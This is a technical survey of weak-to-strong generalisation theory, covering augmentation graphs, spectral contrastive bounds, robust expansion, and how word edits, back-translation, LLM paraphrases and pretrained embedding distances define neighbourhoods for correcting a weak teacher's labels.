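This loss is a matrix factorisation in disguise. The normalised adjacency matrix of the graph has the entry w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) for each pair of vertices. Suppose one wants to give each vertex a vector u(x) with k entries, so that the products u(x) · u(x′) reproduce the matrix as closely as possible in squared error. Write u(x) = √w(x) · φ(x) and multiply out the square. Each pair then contributes

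w(x, x′)²/(w(x)w(x′)) − 2w(x, x′) φ(x) · φ(x′) + w(x)w(x′) (φ(x) · φ(x′))².

The first of these terms does not involve φ. In the second, w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ from one original, and in the third, w(x)w(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently. The sum over all pairs is therefore a constant plus L(φ). Training can minimise the loss by sampling pairs of augmentations, without building the graph, which would be extremely large.

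The best k-dimensional factorisation uses the matrix's k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the six-vertex graph the eigenvalues are 1, 0.97 and four negative numbers, so two dimensions capture the structure. The first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for all six examples. The second is about +1.01 for the two ordinary examples in one class and +0.94 for its bridge example, and the other class has the same values with a minus sign. A probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate therefore classifies all six examples correctly.

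The proof of the bound generalises this. If the best predictor misses the label of an augmented example with probability α, its answers for two augmentations of one original differ at most 2α of the time, so they rarely change along an edge. Eigenvectors beyond the first k do change along edges, by an amount that depends on λ, the gap between 1 and the (k+1)-th eigenvalue. Only a small part of the predictor can therefore lie outside the first k eigenvectors, at most α/λ in mean squared error. In the small graph, 1.6% of random edges cross between the classes, and half of that, 0.8%, divided by the gap of 1.45 gives a limit of about 0.6%. Replacing λ with ρ² through Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to conductance, gives the bound.

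### From true labels to a teacher's labels

The theorem does not cover a probe trained on the teacher's labels, which are the only labels a weak-to-strong student has. Even so, the six-vertex graph shows how much the embeddings help.

The two ordinary members of a class have identical embeddings. If the teacher mislabels one of them, a probe cannot reproduce the error without also mislabelling the other, so the best-fitting probe corrects it. The bridge example sits at 0.94 instead of 1.01, so if the teacher mislabels it, a probe with its cut-off between those two values can match all six of the teacher's labels, including the wrong one. A least-squares probe with targets of +1 and −1 instead gives the mislabelled bridge example a score of about +0.32, which is on the correct side of zero. HaoChen and colleagues also use a squared loss for their probe, though a capped one.

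If the teacher mislabels two of the three members of a class, the least-squares probe mislabels all three. The advantage with the swans disappears for the same reason, since the probe gets each separate cluster right only if the teacher is mostly right on it.

Conductance also limits the errors of any student, probe or not, that treats augmentations consistently. If a student is wrong on a set U inside one class and right on the rest of the class, then, ignoring links between classes, every edge that leaves U connects two examples that the student labels differently. These edges make up 2 × conductance(U) × P(U) of all random pairs. If the student labels only 1% of pairs inconsistently and U has conductance 0.5, then U can contain at most 1% of the augmented examples. If its conductance is 0.05, the limit is 10%. The teacher's errors are therefore hardest to correct when they fill a set with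 low conductance.

### Weighted edges, yes-or-no neighbours and robust expansion

In the six-vertex graph, two of the six examples, a third of the data, have a neighbour in the other class by a yes-or-no count. By the weighted count, 1.6% of random pairs cross between the classes. If the bridge were a hundred times weaker, the weighted figure would fall to almost zero, but the yes-or-no figure would still be a third. Weighting also reduces the benefit of having many same-class neighbours when each is reachable only through rare augmentations.

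Zhang and colleagues also use yes-or-no edges, but they count the steps between images. In their graph, two original images have an edge if they share an augmented view, and a path must link any two images in the same class. If the model's embeddings of two views of one image differ by at most ε, then embeddings along a path of D steps can differ by about Dε. Their bound on the gap between the contrastive loss and the classification loss therefore contains the term 2Dε, which is smaller when paths are short. A step through an extremely rare crop counts as much as any other, because the bound assumes that the ε limit holds for every pair of views of the same image.

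Lang and colleagues also use a weighted graph, but its vertices are the examples themselves, and the edge between two neighbours x and x′ has the weight P(x) · P(x′). The yes-or-no neighbourhood decides whether there is an edge, and the weight depends only on how common the two examples are. The edges from a review to an obvious paraphrase and to a far-fetched one therefore have the same weight if the two paraphrases are equally common. In the graph of HaoChen and colleagues, with paraphrasing as the augmentation, the edge to the far-fetched one would have less weight.

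They need the weights to define *robust expansion*, their condition for students with only average-case robustness. For a set U of bad points and the good points A, the robust size of the neighbourhood is

min { P(V | A) : w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U) }.

Robust expansion concerns the sets V that retain at least a share 1 − η of the link weight of U. Even the V with the fewest good points must contain a share of the good points greater than c times the share of the bad points that are in U. When η = 0, this is ordinary expansion.

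In the earlier example, 20 of the 24 good neighbours depended on only 5% of the link weight. With these weights, that can happen when a student keeps one very common error and one rare one. Suppose each of the 80 good reviews has probability 0.01, and the two errors have probabilities 0.099 and 0.001, which together make up half the probability of the bad points. If the common error has four good neighbours and the rare one has the other 20, the rare error's links make up 4.8% of the link weight. With η = 5%, V can leave out all 20, so the expansion ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.1, below the 0.25 that the counting argument required.

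The share η is measured against all of U's links, including those to other bad points. If no more than 5% of U's link weight leads to good points, then V can leave out every good point and the robust size is zero. A set of errors that mostly resemble each other therefore fails this test even when it has a large number of good neighbours.

### Do augmentations of different images overlap at all?

HaoChen and colleagues expect α to be extremely small for ordinary photographs, even though Aubret and colleagues found that 15% of crop pairs showed different things. Both can hold because α refers to the best possible predictor. If a crop contains only the grass behind a hedgehog, the exact pattern of the grass may still identify the photograph, and therefore its label.

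But the same fact also makes ρ small. If nearly every crop can be traced to its photograph, then crops of different photographs almost never coincide, and the graph nearly splits into one cluster per photograph. The bound then divides one number near zero by another. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) quantify this objection in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. If a predictor can identify the source of an augmented example with error rate τ, and the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are originals, then the eigenvalue gap λ is at most about 2τ.

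They measured τ on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to identify which of the class's 5,000 images an augmented image came from. On new augmentations, the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time, even with the full set of crops, flips, colour changes and blurring normally used in contrastive learning. An error of 0.5% limits λ to about 0.01, so α would have to be well below 1% for the bound to be informative.

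This measurement is inconclusive because it covers 5,000 images per class, whereas the theory is about the population. The population includes images far more similar to each other than any two in CIFAR-10, and a classifier might confuse them.

Another experiment by Saunshi and colleagues avoids this difficulty by removing all overlap. They added to each image a few pseudorandom pixels that identified it even after augmentation. The ResNet-18 ignored these pixels and still learned embeddings that separated the classes well. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which are more flexible architectures, reached a much lower contrastive loss, but probes on their embeddings did little better than guessing. All three models had the same data, augmentations and graph, so no guarantee based on the graph and the loss alone can explain why only the ResNet-18 succeeded.

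Saunshi and colleagues also prove that this failure is general. If augmentations of different images never overlap, we can shuffle which image gets which position in any embedding. The two augmentations of each image still lie together, so the contrastive loss need not get worse, but the positions no longer relate to the classes.

Their synthetic example shows the role of the model class. Each original is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies all the other entries by one random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves the signs, so each original can be recovered from any of its augmentations, and no two originals share an augmentation.

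| Embedding | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the worst loss of the five but almost the best accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, raises the network's accuracy by 15 points but barely changes its loss.

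The pattern also appears in text. Saunshi and colleagues tested news articles on four topics, using random deletion of 30% of the words as the augmentation. A bag-of-words model classified the topics with about 90% accuracy, while a transformer achieved a very low contrastive loss but failed to classify them. When the augmentation returned either the first or the second half of an article, a recurrent network failed too. Both networks recovered once the augmentation sometimes returned the full article, although this change should not make different articles overlap more than before.

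### Counting only the clusters a model can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and repair the theory. They keep the graph but ask how well connected a cluster looks to the functions that the model class contains. For a cluster S and a function g, they compute

Q(g) = E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / E[(g(x) − g(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ are two augmentations of one original and x′ is an independent draw, all from S. The ratio compares how much g varies along edges with how much it varies overall. If S consists of two disconnected halves, a function that is 0 on one half and 1 on the other has Q = 0. But this only matters if the model class contains such a function. Let β be the smallest Q that the class can achieve within any cluster. For clusters of equal size, and as long as few pairs cross between them, the error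 of the probe in squared terms is at most about the probability of such a crossing divided by β.

In the synthetic example, an unrestricted function can take the sign of a rescaled entry, which never changes under augmentation, so it can split the data at that entry with Q = 0. A linear function can only use the entry's rescaled value. Two augmentations of one original multiply the entry by different random factors, and the mean squared difference between the resulting values is 1/6. For independent originals the sign may also differ, and the mean squared difference is 2/3. Q is the ratio of the two, 1/4, and the irrelevant entries do not divide the data into clusters for the linear model.

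Restricting the model to be linear allows a much smaller embedding. In their variant of the example, with 20 entries of which three survive augmentation unchanged, a linear model needs three dimensions for any task that depends on one of those three entries. An unrestricted model can fail even with up to 2¹⁹ (524,288) dimensions.

Lang and colleagues similarly require expansion only for mistake sets that the student's class can produce. In both theories, a data set with severe gaps can still work if the model cannot exploit them. But both also require the restricted class to contain a function that marks the true clusters. HaoChen and Ma further need the number of dimensions to equal the number of clusters, because a limited model may fill spare dimensions with useless features. They also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found only a few clusters that it could separate, which fits the same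 architecture's success with the identifying pixels.

### Connectivity measured on real images

Nobody can list all crops of all possible images, so researchers measure an approximation of the graph. Zhang and colleagues took a random subset of CIFAR-10 test images, made 20 random crops of each, and computed embeddings of the crops with a pretrained model. They drew an edge between two images if the embeddings of their most similar crops were close enough. They also recorded the accuracy of contrastive learning at each crop strength.

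| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Edges within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | hardly any edges at all | 25% |
| 8% to 100% | 96.4% | 75% |
| 1% to 3% | 12.4% | 29% |

With ten equally common classes, about 10% of randomly drawn edges would fall within a class. Crops of 1% to 3% do barely better than this, so such tiny patches carry almost no information about the class. The 96.4% at normal strength is encouraging, but it comes from a pretrained model's embeddings rather than from crops that actually coincide. A pretrained model already places images of the same class near each other, so the figure reflects the model as much as the augmentation.

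Zhang and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no labels. For each crop, they check whether some crop of another image is at least as close to it as the farthest crop of its own image. They call the share of crops that meet this condition the average confusion ratio. It rises steadily as crops get stronger, while accuracy rises and then falls. The ratio counts a car that resembles another car the same as a car that resembles a horse, so a high value is no evidence of a good neighbourhood. The change in the ratio during training followed accuracy much more closely, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

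Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, measured how strongly augmentation links whole groups of images. Their student has labels in one domain, such as sketches, and must classify images from another, such as photographs. A student whose teacher abstains on all photographs would be in the same position. To estimate the link between two groups, they trained a classifier to tell augmented images of one group from those of the other and recorded its error. An error near 50% would mean that the groups are indistinguishable, and an error near zero would mean that they hardly overlap.

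| The two groups differ in | Living-17, classifier trained from scratch | DomainNet, trained from scratch | DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 36.6% | 27.4% | 4.6% |
| Class only | 21.4% | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Domain and class | 19.6% | 25.1% | 0.5% |

Their theory requires groups that differ in both respects to have the weakest link, and this holds in every column. They show why the theory requires this with a model of four groups (sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies). If clock sketches had stronger links to butterfly photographs than to clock photographs, a probe trained on the sketches could label every photograph wrongly.

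The absolute numbers are much less reliable. On DomainNet, the estimated overlap between classes falls from 32.9% to 1.4% when a pretrained CLIP model replaces a classifier trained from scratch, and the order of the first two rows reverses. Shen and colleagues note that the classifiers trained from scratch had little data and probably overestimate the overlap. The CLIP column suggests that real overlap is small, as Saunshi and colleagues argue. But it also suggests that links between examples of the same class in different domains are about eight times as strong as links between examples that differ in both domain and class.

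These ratios predict results fairly well. For twelve pairs of DomainNet domains, a formula with two fitted exponents explained 78% of the variation in how much accuracy on the new domain improved over the worst pairing. Twelve points are few for such a fit, but an intervention on Living-17 supports it. Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to their domain, which removed the images that connect the domains. Accuracy on the new domain fell by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size. It was also lower than with subsets of the least clear-cut images, so the connecting images seem to matter more than their number alone would suggest.

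## Text neighbourhoods from word edits and paraphrases

Pixel values vary continuously, so every photograph has others that differ from it by almost nothing. Text is discrete, so any other sentence differs from "I would not recommend this film" by at least one character, and a small enough radius contains no other sentence. A radius of one word includes "I would recommend this film", which has the opposite label. "Save your money and watch something else" has the same label as the original but shares no words with it, so counting changed words puts it further away than the sentence with the opposite label.

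The augmentation part of the image definition still works for text. If the radius r is zero, B(x) contains only x and its augmentations, and two texts are neighbours when their sets share a text. But text has no counterpart to the tiny shifts that make a Gaussian class expand, so any expansion has to come from the augmentations.

### Deleting and replacing words

The simplest text augmentations edit single words. Easy Data Augmentation, a common method, replaces words with synonyms and randomly inserts, swaps and deletes others. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares it with ten other methods on seven datasets.

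Word edits link a text to near copies of itself. Suppose an augmentation may replace up to 10% of the words in a 200-word review. Two such reviews can then share an augmentation only if they differ in at most 40 positions. The other 160 or more words must match in the same places, which practically never happens with independently written reviews.

Near copies can still be useful when the teacher is a keyword rule. Deleting "incredible" and adding "horrible" turns a review complaining about an incredible waste of time into one that the rule labels correctly. Correcting a teacher this way is harder when its errors depend on the meaning of whole sentences.

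An edit is more likely to change a text's label when only a few words express that label. If each word has a 10% chance of deletion, "I would not recommend this film" loses its "not" one time in ten. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so deleting some of its words is less likely to change its label.

Protecting important words from replacement helps, but which words are important depends on the task. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) replaced only words with low TF-IDF scores for topic classification. Words score high if they are frequent in one text and rare in others, so an article about volcanoes keeps "lava". But "not" scores low because it is common everywhere, so the same rule would allow replacing it in a film review.

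### Translating a text into another language and back

Xie and colleagues used back-translation for sentiment classification. They translated each sentence from English into French and back, sampling the translations at random because they found that diverse paraphrases worked better. They trained a classifier to make the same prediction for a text and its back-translation. With 20 labelled examples, the classifier reached an error rate of 4.2% on IMDb film reviews.

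Their explanation uses a graph in which an edge joins two texts if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes a label, one labelled example is enough to label everything connected to it. With k equally large components and m labelled examples, the average share of texts in components with no labelled example is (1 − 1/k)^m. With 20 labelled examples, this share is about 4.6% for seven components, close to the error they observed, and 98% for 1,000 components.

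Translating a review of a western into French and back does not turn it into a review of a romance, so back-translation is very unlikely to connect all film reviews into about seven groups. The classifier must have carried labels between texts that the augmentation does not connect. Its success is therefore weak evidence that back-translation makes a class expand.

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that random word replacement matched or beat back-translation on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. On scientific text, which the translation models had not seen in training, back-translation lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by 7.5 points compared with ordinary supervised training.

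### Paraphrases sampled from a language model

A language model can reword a text much more freely than a translation system. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared both on short Reddit comments with emotion labels. For each comment and its new version, they measured the share of words not in common and the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

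| Method | Words not shared | Embedding similarity | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, DeepL | 50% | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 58% | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Paraphrase, GPT-4 | 82% | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 80% | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 96% | 0.15 | 2.33 |

GPT-4's paraphrases changed far more words than its back-translations did, but were somewhat less similar to the original texts. The last row looks like a failure, because texts more than twice as long, with a similarity of only 0.15, are unlikely to be rewordings. Using a newer model therefore doesn't guarantee a sound neighbourhood.

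These figures measure similarity, but a similar paraphrase can still have a different label. For sentiment, the evidence suggests that paraphrasing changes the strength of an opinion more easily than its direction. *CLEAR* (2025) measured the sentiment of arguments before and after Llama 3.1 rewrote them to improve them. Nearly half became more negative by over a fifth of their original score, and more than a quarter became more positive by over a fifth. The average score changed only slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%.

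In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), by contrast, language models that revised essays increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the model and the instructions. Changes of this size would often leave a clearly positive review positive but could easily move a review from four stars to three, so paraphrase neighbourhoods are safer for two sentiment classes than for five.

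*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audits 400 paraphrases of questions with numerical content. The numbers differed from the original in 13 paraphrases (3.25%), but all 13 gave an equivalent quantity, such as "10 years" for "a decade". The audit compared only numbers, so it would miss a change from "at least five" to "more than five".

Some of the paraphrases also included part of the solution. One problem mentioned five pen pals, two of whom no longer got letters, and its paraphrase referred only to the remaining three, which made the question easier without changing the answer. This may help correct a weak teacher, because a teacher that fails on the original may get the easier version right, which gives the bad point a good neighbour.

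### Prompt, temperature and filters

"Paraphrase" covers several different operations. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a dozen rewriting prompts, such as asking a model to rephrase, polish, shorten or formalise a text. Each prompt defines a different neighbourhood. *Say It Another Way* (2025) sorted paraphrases from a prompt that did not specify a type, and most fell under formal style or synonym substitution. This suggests that an unspecific prompt covers a narrow range of rewordings, although the result is rough because the sorting rules produce many false positives.

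Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate news articles into another language and back, up to 100 times. The translations preserved more facts when the prompt forbade adding, omitting or changing details than when it simply asked for a translation.

Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also had a large effect. At temperatures near zero, the articles lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at 1.0 they kept losing facts. But a temperature of zero gives each text only one paraphrase. Sampling several paraphrases per text at a moderate temperature gives more neighbours, and filters can then remove the bad ones.

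A filter that checks whether a rewording preserves meaning usually sets a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. A strict minimum favours rewordings that change little. In the comparison above, a threshold of 0.8 is higher than the average similarity for GPT-4 paraphrases but lower than the average for GPT-4 back-translations, so it would tend to remove the versions that change the wording most.

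A fluency filter can use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, sampled several paraphrases at each step and compared ways of choosing among them. They found that the highest-perplexity candidates were the most varied but lost more of the meaning, and they recommend choosing at random.

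Neither filter checks the label. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) describes a direct check, in which a language model picks the best label for each new text from a list. Lang and colleagues instead rejected a paraphrase if a classifier trained on true labels indicated that its class had changed. That classifier was wrong on about 10.6% of reviews, so it may have missed some label changes. Both checks also need a labeller that is better than the teacher. They are therefore suitable for studying whether a neighbourhood satisfies the theory, but someone with only a weak teacher cannot use them.

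Even a perfect meaning filter would not guarantee robustness. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that paraphrases with the same meaning can change a model's answer from right to wrong. In one pair, the model increasingly favoured the correct answer in its later layers when given the original question, but shifted towards the incorrect answer when given the paraphrase. Both questions had the same true label, so separation held, but the model was not robust on that pair.

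### One rewording or a chain

Paraphrasing a paraphrase reaches texts that a single step would not, but small changes in meaning add up. An invented example starts with a mildly positive review:

- Original: "The plot is thin, but I would happily watch it again."
- Step 1: "The story is slight, but I wouldn't mind seeing it again."
- Step 2: "There isn't much of a story, though it would be all right to see again."
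- Step 3: "There isn't much of a story, and it is all right to watch."
- Step 4: "The story is lacking, and the film is just about watchable."
- Step 5: "The story is poor, and the film is barely watchable."

Each sentence is an acceptable paraphrase of the one before, but the first recommends the film and the last does not. If every step had an independent 2% chance of changing the label, about 10% of five-step chains would contain a change. A student that is robust at every step gives the whole chain one label, so it mislabels at least one end.

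Real translation chains drift at very different speeds depending on what one measures. Mohamed and colleagues ran one chain through Thai, starting with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds the fine went to a bus, and after 100 rounds a small car received compensation because a rock had hit it. A label for who was at fault would have changed, but the topic was still a road accident. Llama 3.1 8B lost facts about four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French.

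In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models rephrase texts 50 times in a row. The distribution of sentiment scores changed little, but toxicity scores quickly fell to nearly zero. The same prompt is therefore reasonably safe for preserving sentiment labels but very damaging to toxicity labels.

Long chains of paraphrases also produce fewer new wordings than one might expect. Wang and colleagues ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. When GPT-4o-mini reworded paragraphs, the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.2 between versions two steps apart, compared with 0.68 between a direct paraphrase and its source.

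Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, observed the same without random sampling. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced on average 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the dataset, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. But sentences that differ only in spelling or punctuation count as distinct, so these counts are a poor measure of how much the content varies.

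Several independent paraphrases of the original therefore seem a better default than one long chain, since each is only one step from the original and its true label. Chains can still help somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added five rounds of paraphrases to the training data for a news-topic classifier, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.4% if they kept the most surprising candidates and to 83.8% if they kept the least surprising.

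### When A leads to B but B rarely leads back

The theorems of Lang and colleagues need a symmetric neighbourhood, but paraphrasing with a language model is not symmetric. A model will readily turn "wot a film!! cant belive they cut the ending tho" into "What a film! I can't believe they cut the ending," but it will almost never do the reverse.

Wang and colleagues measured this asymmetry. At the start of a chain, predicting the paraphrase from the original is easy, but the reverse is hard. After a few rounds, both directions are about equally easy. So the problem is worst in the first step, from human writing to model writing, which is the step that matters for a dataset of human reviews.

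Xie and colleagues assume that augmentation is symmetric, meaning that if it can turn text A into text B with any probability above zero, it can also turn B into A. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary meets this condition because it gives every text some tiny probability, but this also makes every text a neighbour of every other, including those with the opposite label. A usable neighbourhood therefore needs a minimum probability, and symmetry can then fail, because B may be a likely paraphrase of A when A is an unlikely paraphrase of B.

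One solution is to call A and B neighbours if *either* is a likely paraphrase of the other. This keeps the link between the careless review and its tidy version. The tidy version is then a neighbour of every careless review that it is a likely paraphrase of, and the student must give nearly all of those reviews the same label. Requiring *both* directions would remove many links between human texts and their paraphrases.

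A third definition follows the augmentation graph and links two texts if some text is a likely paraphrase of both. This relation is symmetric, and it makes use of paraphrases that are improbable in the data. For example, if the data are human reviews, a paraphrase in a language model's typical style may have almost no probability among them, so linking a human review to it adds almost nothing to expansion. The third definition also links two human reviews that share this paraphrase, and that link does add to expansion.

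Bland paraphrases can make reviews with opposite sentiments neighbours. For example, "The film has its strengths and weaknesses" could paraphrase both a mildly positive review and a mildly negative one. A higher minimum probability or a stricter prompt reduces this risk but also removes useful links.

### Tasks whose labels survive rewording

Paraphrase neighbourhoods are most plausible when the label depends on what a text is about or on the overall opinion it expresses. Topic is probably the safest case, since even the badly garbled story about the lorry stayed on topic. Two-class sentiment is also reasonable, although paraphrasing could change the label of a lukewarm or sarcastic review. Emotion labels are harder, because annoyance and anger may differ only in the choice of words.

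Paraphrasing does not preserve labels that depend on the wording itself. A language model asked to reword an ungrammatical sentence will normally correct it, so the sentence's neighbours belong to the other class. Language models also tend to paraphrase in a formal style, which changes labels for formality or dialect. In authorship attribution, the paraphrase replaces the word choices that identify the author. The results of Perez and colleagues indicate that paraphrasing also fails to preserve toxicity labels, although toxicity seems to depend on content.

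Preferences between chatbot answers, one of the tasks on which Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalisation, lie somewhere in between. People may prefer an answer for its content, tone or length, and rewording can change the tone and length. For example, GPT-4's paraphrases in the table above were a quarter longer than the originals.

A free paraphrase of mathematics or code may not preserve its exact meaning. Replacing "less than" with "at most" can change the answer to a problem, and replacing "<" with "<=" can break a program. Code does have safer augmentations, such as consistently renaming a variable, which normally leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Tests can also catch many of the edits that change behaviour.

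### Other wordings, but rarely other content

Even when paraphrases keep the label, they rarely link different texts. A positive review of a horror film has thousands of paraphrases, but all of them are positive reviews of that film, so none links it to a review of a comedy. Image crops can link different cars through a shared tyre, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the details that distinguish the original. Short texts are an exception, since many people write "Great film!" about different films.

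Suppose the class of 100 examples with 20 teacher errors consists of 20 families, each with five wordings of the same content, and paraphrases link only members of the same family. A set made up of whole families then has no neighbours outside itself, so it does not expand. The theorem of Wei and colleagues cannot apply, because it requires every small set to more than triple in size when its neighbours are added.

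Lang and colleagues' condition can still hold, because it only counts good neighbours of bad points. If the teacher gets one wording wrong in every family, each error has four good neighbours and the expansion factor is 1, above the threshold of 0.25. The factor falls to zero if the errors instead fill four whole families, because they then have no good neighbours. In general, a robust student that can treat each family separately fits the pseudolabels best by giving each family the label that the teacher gave to most of its members. One could get the same result without a student by taking a majority vote over the teacher's labels for several paraphrases of each text.

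The student can do better than this vote if its model class cannot treat each family separately. Suppose the teacher gets four of five wordings wrong in three families, one of five wrong in eight others, and everything right in the remaining nine. A student that can treat families separately keeps the errors in the first three, because it then disagrees with the teacher on 11 labels, compared with 20 if it corrected everything. Now suppose the student must get all 11 affected families right or all 11 wrong. Getting them wrong would mean disagreeing with 35 correct labels, so it corrects all 20 errors. The paraphrases link the wordings within each family, and the families are linked to each other through the limits of the model class.

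The *teacher's* sensitivity to wording is therefore useful, even though the student's is harmful. A keyword rule is extremely sensitive, so Lang and colleagues could turn texts it mislabelled into texts it labelled correctly by having a paraphraser swap one keyword for the other. *Hallucination-R1* suggests that language models have some of this sensitivity too. But if a teacher labels every positive review of a horror film negative, however it is worded, it will mislabel the paraphrases as well.

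A looser prompt can reach other content, but it can also shift the sentiment. When Perez and colleagues also asked models to write a new text inspired by the one they received, the results drifted towards more positive sentiment than with rephrasing. Another way to reach other content is to retrieve existing texts. For each example of a rare class, one method in Inoshita's comparison moves part of the way towards a similar example in embedding space and returns the nearest real text from the same class. None of the methods based on language models did significantly better than this one, and the gap was largest, at about 0.06 in F1, on the dataset with 28 emotions. The retrieval method reaches different content and keeps the label by design, but only because the class of each text is already known.

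## Neighbourhoods from distance in a pretrained embedding space

A paraphrase of a horror-film review is still about the same horror film. Linking it to a positive review of a comedy takes a measure of similarity that ignores most of the content, and the embeddings of a pretrained model may provide one. Besides paraphrases, Lang and colleagues suggest this neighbourhood, which we can call an *embedding ball*:

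N(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ r}

Here φ(x) is the vector that the model assigns to x, and the neighbours of x are all examples whose vectors lie within distance r of φ(x). The relation is symmetric because distance is symmetric. Lang and colleagues used paraphrases in their own measurements, so most of the evidence on neighbourhoods based on embedding distance comes from other work.

### Which model, layer, metric and radius

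Which inputs lie close together depends on how the embedding model was trained. A model trained to place paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its correct long answer (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared four embeddings for recognising basketball videos. Nearby frames shared a label more reliably with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, than with two networks trained to classify images or with raw pixels. The paper's labelling method was also most accurate with CLIP.

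The neighbourhoods also depend on the text given to the model. In another of their tasks, Spouse, the goal is to predict whether two people named in a newspaper sentence are married. A sentence with several names appears once for each pair, and the copies can have different labels. The copies get identical embeddings, so examples with different labels can lie at distance zero, and no radius can separate them. Adding the question "Are [person 1] and [person 2] spouses?" after the sentence raised F1 from 48.5 to 52.2.

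With a language model, one must also choose a layer and a way to combine the token vectors into one. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured cosine similarities between single words in Pythia, a family of open models. Synonyms and antonyms were modestly distinguishable at the input layer but not in later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a text is closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor that shares many of its words. Averaging all the token vectors generally did better than using only the last one, so it seems the safer default.

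The usual metrics are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. If every embedding has length 1, they are equivalent, because

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = 2 − 2 · cosine.

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.2, or about 0.447. Without this scaling, the two measures can rank neighbours differently, because vectors that point the same way may differ in length.

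A radius that works for one embedding model may be useless for another. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), generated answers had cosine similarities of 0.991 to 0.995 with the reference summaries, but only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers passed an automatic check for whether one text follows from the other. In that embedding, a cut-off of 0.9 would treat texts as neighbours even when they hardly support each other. It makes more sense to set the radius relative to the distances between random examples in the same embedding.

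A fixed radius also gives examples in crowded regions many neighbours and isolated examples none. One can instead take each example's k nearest examples as its neighbours, but this relation is not always symmetric. If three embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4, the nearest neighbour of the point at 4 is the point at 1, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 1 is the point at 0. Counting two examples as neighbours if either is on the other's list restores symmetry, but an isolated example may then have neighbours that are far away and belong to another class. Requiring each to be on the other's list removes many of these links, but can leave the example isolated again.

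### Why a linear probe is robust on an embedding ball

A linear probe computes the score s(x) = w · φ(x) + b and predicts one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. For two neighbours,

|s(x) − s(x′)| = |w · (φ(x) − φ(x′))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w‖r.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The score changes most, by ‖w‖ times the distance, when the embedding moves along w. If the margin |s(x)| is greater than ‖w‖r, no neighbour of x can have a score of the opposite sign, so the probe is adversarially robust at x without any special training.

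For a probe with ‖w‖ = 5 on embeddings of length 1, the guarantee requires these margins. The last column gives each margin as a predicted probability, assuming a logistic probe.

| Lowest cosine in the ball | Radius | Margin needed | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 0.96 | 0.283 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.447 | 2.24 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 0.632 | 3.16 | 96% |

With a cosine of 0.9, the guarantee covers every example that the probe classifies with more than 90% confidence. The distance |s(x)|/‖w‖ between the embedding and the probe's boundary has to exceed r. Making w longer does not help, since doubling w and b doubles both the scores and the margin needed.

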